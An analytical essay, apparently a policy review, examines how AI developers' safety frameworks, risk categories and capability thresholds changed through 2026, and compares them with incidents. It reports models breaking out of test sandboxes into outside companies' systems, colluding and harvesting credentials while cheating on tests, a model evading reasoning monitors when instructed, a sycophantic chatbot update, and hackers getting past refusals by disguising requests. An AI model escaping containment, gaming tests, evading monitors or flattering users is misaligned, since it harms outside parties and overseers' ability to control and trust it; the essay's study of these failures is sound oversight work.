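A proposal by Anthropic (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would make a list of categories more permanent. It has four "Enumerated Risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Companies would test for these risks, publish reports on them every six months and hire independent evaluators to check the results. Anthropic also wants government to help fund evaluators and explore licensing them, which would create a profession organised around the four categories.

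Anthropic expects that the list may need to change, but the yearly review it proposes, much like California's, covers only which developers the law applies to. Under one of its options for enforcement, an agency could act against a company only for specified violations, such as a missing report or a significant risk in one of the four categories. Anthropic's reason is to prevent government overreach, which is a fair concern because an agency that could add risks at will could use that power against a company it disliked. But if the agency found a serious fifth danger, it couldn't block a model on that ground until somebody changed the list.

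### A category returns

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, has the same four categories as the Code. Its description of cyberattacks repeats the Code's phrases about automated vulnerability discovery and attack scaling, while its description of loss of control takes its list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) from California's law. The fourth category, harmful manipulation, restores much of the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped thirteen months earlier.

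OpenAI very probably included persuasion in the new document because of the law. It announced that the document focuses on "specific regulatory obligations" and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. If OpenAI had changed its mind about persuasion, it could have restored the category in the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind's manipulation category is a less certain case. Google added it in September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared, which fits a legal explanation. But Google may have had its own reasons, and Nvidia had listed manipulation before the Code was final.

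OpenAI has restored manipulation as a category but has defined little for it. The new document sets three tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. It sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation.

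Because of the law, OpenAI's public summary again names manipulation as a category and includes some commitment to work on it, but it sets no level of manipulation at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model. This seems to fall short of the Code, which asks for measurable tiers for every systemic risk that a company identifies. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

### What law can't explain

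Biology and cyberattacks were on OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists in 2023, well before the Code or the state laws, so neither can explain why the two categories lasted through their first years. Automated AI research is stronger evidence that companies don't keep categories mainly to satisfy regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic all covered it in December 2025, even though the state definitions don't name it and the Code mentions it only as one source of risk, mainly under loss of control. Anthropic has since asked governments to put it into law.

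The laws will probably matter most when a company wants to remove a category. A company can add any risk it likes to its own framework, but it now has to keep assessing the ones that the law names, even if they don't meet its own criteria. A company that has signed the Code can't stop assessing manipulation in Europe unless it withdraws from it and satisfies the AI Office in some other way. In California it could still drop manipulation, but if that materially changed its published framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

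## What happens to a threshold when models approach it?

Even where a law requires a company to keep a category, the company usually decides how capable a model must be to cross the threshold. In 2025 and 2026, models came close to three thresholds written when the abilities seemed further away. Anthropic reworded its two, which covered automated AI research and new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI kept the wording of the third, its highest level of hacking ability, but had to decide what a promise to halt development meant in practice.

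### Automated research: the tests stop helping

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two tiers. A model would reach the lower tier, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper tier if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in how efficiently developers use it. By May, Anthropic thought the main danger at the lower tier was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, rather than that someone might steal the model. Once a model reached that tier, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from misalignment and explain how it had dealt with them.

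Within a year, Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the lower tier. Its automated tests of research ability were close to saturation, so a high score was weak evidence that a model could replace a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the tier, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and thought it mostly presented the evidence clearly.

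With the tests close to saturation, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. A second review, by METR (2026), covered the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR thought the evidence was inadequate to support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR had found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

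METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also depended substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, such as internal tests and monitoring.

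### Anthropic gives up the binding tiers

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

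Anthropic's main reason was that safety depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, and it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also gave a practical reason, which was that listing exact controls for models that did not yet exist had proved too rigid.

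The new policy still requires delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability is careful, it must match their precautions, and delay if it can't. Neither commitment applies when three companies are close together and one of them is careless, although a binding promise would matter most in that kind of race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

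Anthropic removed the lower research tier in the rewrite but kept part of what that tier had required, in a separate threshold for AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

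After the rewrite, one threshold for automated research remained, and Anthropic revised it twice in five months. The revisions changed the criterion based on the pace of progress. A model can still meet the threshold the other way, by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

| In force from | What would count as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
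| March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research (lower tier), or dramatically accelerating effective scaling (upper tier) |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Doubling both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help, with further acceleration likely |

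Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and uses it three times as efficiently. Its effective scale-up for the year is 3 × 3 = 9. Over two normal years it is 9 × 9 = 81, so the developer has doubled its rate of progress if it reaches 81, rather than 18, in a single year.

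This is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. If AI made efficiency improve at twice the usual pace and changed nothing else, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. The total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, or two years of normal progress, without faster growth in computing power, the developer would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which normally takes three years.

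The April clarification therefore mattered, although Anthropic called it minor. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean either kind of doubling. In a small survey of Anthropic staff who used Claude heavily, the median estimate was already that their own productivity had about doubled. Such estimates are probably inflated, but under the looser reading someone could have argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

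In the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries were gone, and AI tools doubled it back. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the overall pace would be the same as before. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and offsetting a slowdown gives no reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" also depends on continued acceleration.

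That definition of an explosion is sensible, but a company can lose control of its research without one. If AI systems did most of the work, people might stop understanding how their models were developed, even if the pace of research stayed steady. Anthropic would have to detect this through the other way of meeting the research threshold, in which models can replace its whole research staff, or through its separate threshold for sabotage. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

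### A threshold met by forecast

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models of 15 July, a week after the July wording took effect, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

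METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, 1.9 would correspond to an effective scale-up of about 65, and the interval would run from 27 to about 470. The threshold of 81 is well inside that interval, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

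The estimate depends even more on the choice of comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which at a rate of 1.9 would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic's policy requires only that it be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so this part of the test is easier to meet than the doubling.

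On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this prospectus with earlier drafts. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it refers to a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety document assessed a single model, while the prospectus concerned the direction of the company's research.

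Using a forecast lets Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in test scores. Anthropic acknowledged in its November drafts that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, the prospectus also doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

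Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious research on security and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. Anthropic started some of this early and had launched the security projects by April 2026. The recommendations for the whole industry are much tougher. They call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model, and Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

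The announcement may not trigger the policy's requirement for outside review, which applies when Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report about a model that has crossed the research threshold. If the threshold counts as met only because a model is expected to cross it, there may be no such model yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

OpenAI's threshold for the same danger is higher. Under its 2025 framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the lagging indicator was met, which is more than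 a year of progress at the 2024 pace.

A company whose research ran at four times its 2024 speed for a year would not meet this indicator. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but to use it OpenAI would need a test that can recognise a superhuman researcher, and Anthropic could no longer tell from its own tests whether a model matched a junior researcher. However, OpenAI's text goes further than Anthropic's promises on what happens once the threshold is reached. At Critical, it calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

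### New weapons: from help to substitution

Anthropic's other reworded threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons, rather than known ones that a novice might copy. In March 2025, the threshold was whether a model could substantially improve the ability of moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. By early 2026, it was whether a model could "significantly help" to produce a novel weapon. In May 2026, Anthropic changed this to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier.

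The new text is far more specific. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, trying to make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without a model, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist, from designing the weapon to releasing it.

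Suppose the team has a 1% chance of success by itself and a 30% chance with the specialist. A model that raised the chance to 8% would make the team eight times as likely to succeed. It's hard to call that help insignificant, but the model would be a poor substitute for the specialist, so it would probably not cross the new threshold. Anthropic has since reported that its models may provide significant uplift without meeting the new wording.

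Anthropic said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". This reason has some merit, because "significantly" was vague and almost any useful chatbot helps a scientist somewhat. If the lack of a world-class specialist is what stops such teams, a threshold should be based on whether a model can fill that role.

Harm can increase a great deal before a bottleneck disappears completely. For known weapons, Anthropic still uses "significantly help", and it applied safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out such help. For the more destructive weapons, it now waits for substitution. Models that can help with known weapons already have the ASL-3 protections, which limits the practical effect of this change. The new threshold determines whether Anthropic extends those protections to a wider range of uses, which would probably mean blocking more legitimate biology, and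 whether it identifies the most worrying paths to a weapon and advises governments on how to detect them.

### Astra reaches Critical

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company should "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected at the time that the document "isn't much of a commitment", since it generally didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

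On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

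*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the work if the monitors flagged a serious violation and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

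The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures. The two-week pause came after OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI might have paused even without the threshold, so the episode is weaker evidence that thresholds change what developers do than its timing suggests.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test was saturated and Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it took over a computer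 through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and it turned an ordinary account on a protected operating system into one with full control.

These results are much more direct evidence of the ability to cause harm than any virology quiz score. Testers can let a model attack real software on their own machines, which is why OpenAI could say that Astra had reached the threshold, rather than only that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems.

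In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases when its usual protections were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

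OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports one result that counts against the safeguards. Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI replied that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol when nobody has told it to evade monitoring. But monitoring is supposed to be the second line of defence if alignment fails, so good behaviour in ordinary tests only partly addresses the problem.

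Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI broke its framework as written, because some training of Astra continued while the company was still working out and introducing its new security requirements. If it began only when OpenAI confirmed the rating, the duty never took effect, because OpenAI announced the rating and the adequacy of the safeguards together. OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days before that announcement. The earlier date fits better with OpenAI's approach in biology, where it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to require High safeguards before release.

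In either case, OpenAI controlled the timing of both decisions and could avoid a halt by finishing the safeguards before the assessment. That isn't necessarily bad, as long as the safeguards exist. But the instruction was supposed to prevent a company from persuading itself that its safeguards are good enough, and it can't do that if the same company judges them.

OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections at each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release.

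### Learning or moving the goalposts?

These changes may mean that companies wrote their first thresholds before they had models to apply them to, and improved them once they did. The changes may instead mean that companies weakened their thresholds as meeting them became expensive.

The timing of Anthropic's changes looks bad, but a company acting in good faith would probably have made many of them at such moments too, because people notice that a definition is ambiguous when they try to apply it to a real model. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first released a model under ASL-3. It gave up the binding tiers two weeks after conceding that it could hardly rule out that a model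 had reached one of them.

Each of the three revisions that Anthropic made to its capability thresholds between April and July 2026 either made a threshold harder to cross or ruled out a reading that would have made it easier to cross. If Anthropic were simply correcting mistakes, one would expect it to find some thresholds that were too high. The new duties it took on in those months were about scrutiny. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews, and it promised to disclose when it redacts a risk report. Three revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and one of them only settled a question that readers had raised.

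Some facts clearly support the learning explanation. Anthropic publishes its old policies and logs its changes, so anyone can make this criticism. In 2024 it also listed its own lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late and others that lacked basic elicitation techniques. METR, which saw private evidence, agreed in its reviews of the February and August reports that the risk from automated research was low. Most importantly, Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold when it could have waited for firmer evidence. A company determined to avoid the threshold would not have done that, although the declaration was much less burdensome than it would have been under the old policy.

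OpenAI's conduct fits the learning interpretation better than Anthropic's rewording does. OpenAI applied the definition it had written in 2025, gave Astra the worst available rating, and accepted delays and a large computing bill. Its handling of the halt fits less well, because it chose the interpretation that let most of its plans go ahead.

The case for moved goalposts is strongest where a change removed a consequence or where outsiders can't check the reason for it. The February 2026 rewrite is one example, because an argument about competitors explains why a pause might be damaging or useless but has no bearing on whether the models had become less dangerous. The novel-weapons threshold is another. Anthropic explained raising it in one clause, and its models may already provide the kind of help the old wording described.

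## Did the lists anticipate the failures that occurred?

A company can carefully define a threshold for the wrong danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had few failures to learn from when they wrote their first frameworks in 2023. By late 2026 they had documented several, which we can compare with what they had planned for.

### How to compare a failure with a list

After something goes wrong, it is easy to find a sentence in a long document that seems to have predicted it. A category as broad as cybersecurity could cover almost anything that happens on a computer. To limit this kind of hindsight, the table compares each failure only with the framework that its developer had in force at the time, and answers three questions:

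1. Did the framework name this kind of failure, in words that a reader would have recognised beforehand? If not, the failure counts as absent.
2. Did the developer test for it at the time, even outside the framework?
3. Was the known harm below the severity bar? For consistency, the bar is always OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

| Failure | List in force | Named? | Tested for? | Below the bar? |
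|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to ChatGPT, April 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Absent | No | Yes |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Absent | Partly | Unclear |
| Espionage using Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, without a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Models entering real companies' systems during tests, 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Ability, but not inclination | Yes |
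| Biological filters missing for contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Ability, but not whether the filters ran | Yes |
| Covertly poor work on safety research, reported November 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Nearly | Apparently not before release | Yes |

By this rule, the companies had clearly named three of the six failures and nearly named a fourth. Counting only dangers tied to a capability threshold would leave two, the break-ins and the missing filters. Counting a warning in any earlier company document would include all six, because outside its framework OpenAI had rules against sycophancy and tests for conversations about suicide.

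### Harm to users' state of mind

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It tried to please users, even by flattering them, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

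OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was released. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

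The users' reactions were probably a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial that asks users which version they prefer is likely to have the same bias.

OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from its framework, but keeping it would probably not have helped with sycophancy. The category covered a model's ability to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model mostly agrees with them. The framework also applies only to releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and a change to an existing model's personality would not normally qualify.

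Even so, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when its only evidence is rough measurements or testers' impressions. Its listing criteria require a risk to be measurable before it becomes a Tracked Category, so OpenAI is evidently willing to hold back a model on weaker evidence than its framework requires.

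The deaths are harder to assess. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the suit as the latest of several over dangerous conversations. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause, so we may never know how many deaths a chatbot contributed to.

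Neither version of OpenAI's framework named this harm, so it doesn't matter which version was in force when each person died. The 2023 persuasion category came closest, but it would not have caught this harm, because a chatbot could seriously harm someone already in crisis with far less persuasive power than the category's highest grade described.

Although the harm was absent from the framework, OpenAI did test for part of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls suicide and self-harm longstanding subjects of its basic safety tests. Only in October 2025 did it add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis. The same document compares two versions of GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult:

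| Subject | Earlier version behaved as intended | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |

The earlier version did best on the subject OpenAI had been testing the longest. This suggests routine testing had helped, though the three sets of conversations may not be equally hard.

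Even the tests for suicide may have missed how such conversations develop. OpenAI built a new set of long conversations for the October update, because a model that responds well at first may respond less well after many messages. OpenAI later described recognising a risk that emerges only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

It's unclear whether the total harm is below the severity threshold. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people a week. Most of them would presumably have been in distress even without ChatGPT. But if its answers contributed to death or grave injury for one in 375 of them, the 2,000 victims would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition. Nobody has published evidence showing whether the true figure is close to that.

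### Espionage: a named danger without a threshold

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

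The policy Anthropic then had in force, which dated from four months earlier, listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability to investigate and gave "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as an example. The campaign closely resembled that example, although the definition refers to destructive attacks and these hackers were stealing information.

Anthropic had also been measuring models' hacking skills, and its tests had shown them doubling in six months. But it had not set a level of skill that would require stronger safeguards, and its new classifiers were aimed at biological weapons.

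A threshold might not have changed much, however. OpenAI had a High threshold for cybersecurity throughout 2025, but according to *Path to Astra*, it did not treat any model as having reached that threshold until February 2026. If Anthropic had defined and applied a threshold similarly, Claude might well have been below it in September. The hackers also got past Claude's refusals by disguising the purpose of their requests, which would have made the requests harder for any classifier to catch.

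Anthropic found the campaign when it noticed suspicious activity after release. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims, and afterwards built better classifiers for malicious hacking. These are ordinary measures against misuse and don't require a capability threshold.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The models obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, so the known harm was far below the severity bar.

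Other developers had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) refers to recent cyber incidents reported by every major AI company. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, CNN and The Indian Express reported.

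The table counts these incidents as one, because four accidents of the same kind at different companies are not four independent tests of the lists. It uses OpenAI's framework because OpenAI published a dated account of what happened.

In that framework, OpenAI warned in April 2025 that models able to bypass its restrictions, "such as sandboxing or monitoring services", could compromise its ability to deal with every other risk. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. OpenAI had also listed loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework* six weeks before the break-in.

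Yet OpenAI was not monitoring all the work in which models could use tools. It said in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in.

This was a failure of coverage rather than imagination. OpenAI had described the danger in print and built a safeguard against it, but had not applied the safeguard where the danger arose, so a longer list of risks would not have helped.

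The framework's wording may have contributed to the gap. OpenAI required High-standard protection against misaligned models only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test isn't obviously a deployment. Its warning also concerned models that combined hacking skill with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, so OpenAI had set no level at which a model would count as having it. The company could therefore have fully followed its safeguard requirements and still left these tests unmonitored.

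Constantin reported another reason from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI had foreseen that some model might escape, but the failure was partly that it did not imagine this one could.

Capability thresholds make this mistake more likely. A developer tests a model to find out how much protection it needs, so the tests have to be run before the developer knows the answer. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some of the usual protections to measure the models' full ability. A more cautious developer would assume that a model has the ability being tested until the results are in.

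OpenAI's tests also measured whether its models could break into systems, not whether they were inclined to. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily models attack the systems around them while working on a hacking task. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. OpenAI built the test within about five weeks of the discovery, so it could probably have built some version earlier, although the work must have been easier once it knew what to look for.

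OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting exactly this behaviour.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In late May, an internal team noticed models getting disallowed internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the earlier behaviour was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

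OpenAI's framework does not seem to have anticipated some of what happened. Models working on separate tasks began to cooperate without permission and adopted goals from one another. The framework mentions collusion, but only between a model and the models that oversee it. Some models stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles the resource gathering that Omohundro had reasoned about, but it only weakly supports his reasoning, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating, and the models may simply have learned a habit.

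OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This closes most of the gap, but the rule still depends on judging a model's capability correctly. OpenAI had misjudged the capability of the model that did most of the damage in July, a model about the same size as Sol.

### Missing biological filters

Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors recruited them, and many vendors did not screen well enough to keep out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned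 off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody was reviewing these conversations.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model's safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The search is fairly good evidence for that, though staff would have missed any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

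Like the break-in at Hugging Face, this was a failure of coverage. Anthropic had identified the danger, tested its models for it and built the safeguard. Its biological tests could not have revealed the problem because they measure what a model knows, not whether a filter is on. Someone could have found it by sending a forbidden request through each route people use to reach the model.

Here too, though, the failure was partly one of imagination, because Anthropic had anticipated the harm but overlooked one of the ways to bring it about. Anthropic wrote that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. Its threat model described an attacker's education, money and time in some detail, but apparently nobody had asked whether the attacker might get a job rating Claude's answers.

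Anthropic concluded from this that other gaps of the same kind probably exist. Its February assessment had rated the risk its models posed as very low, and it revised that rating to low. Few companies correct a published safety report in this way. The correction suggests that a confident assessment can depend on safeguards that nobody has checked are running.

### Covertly poor safety research

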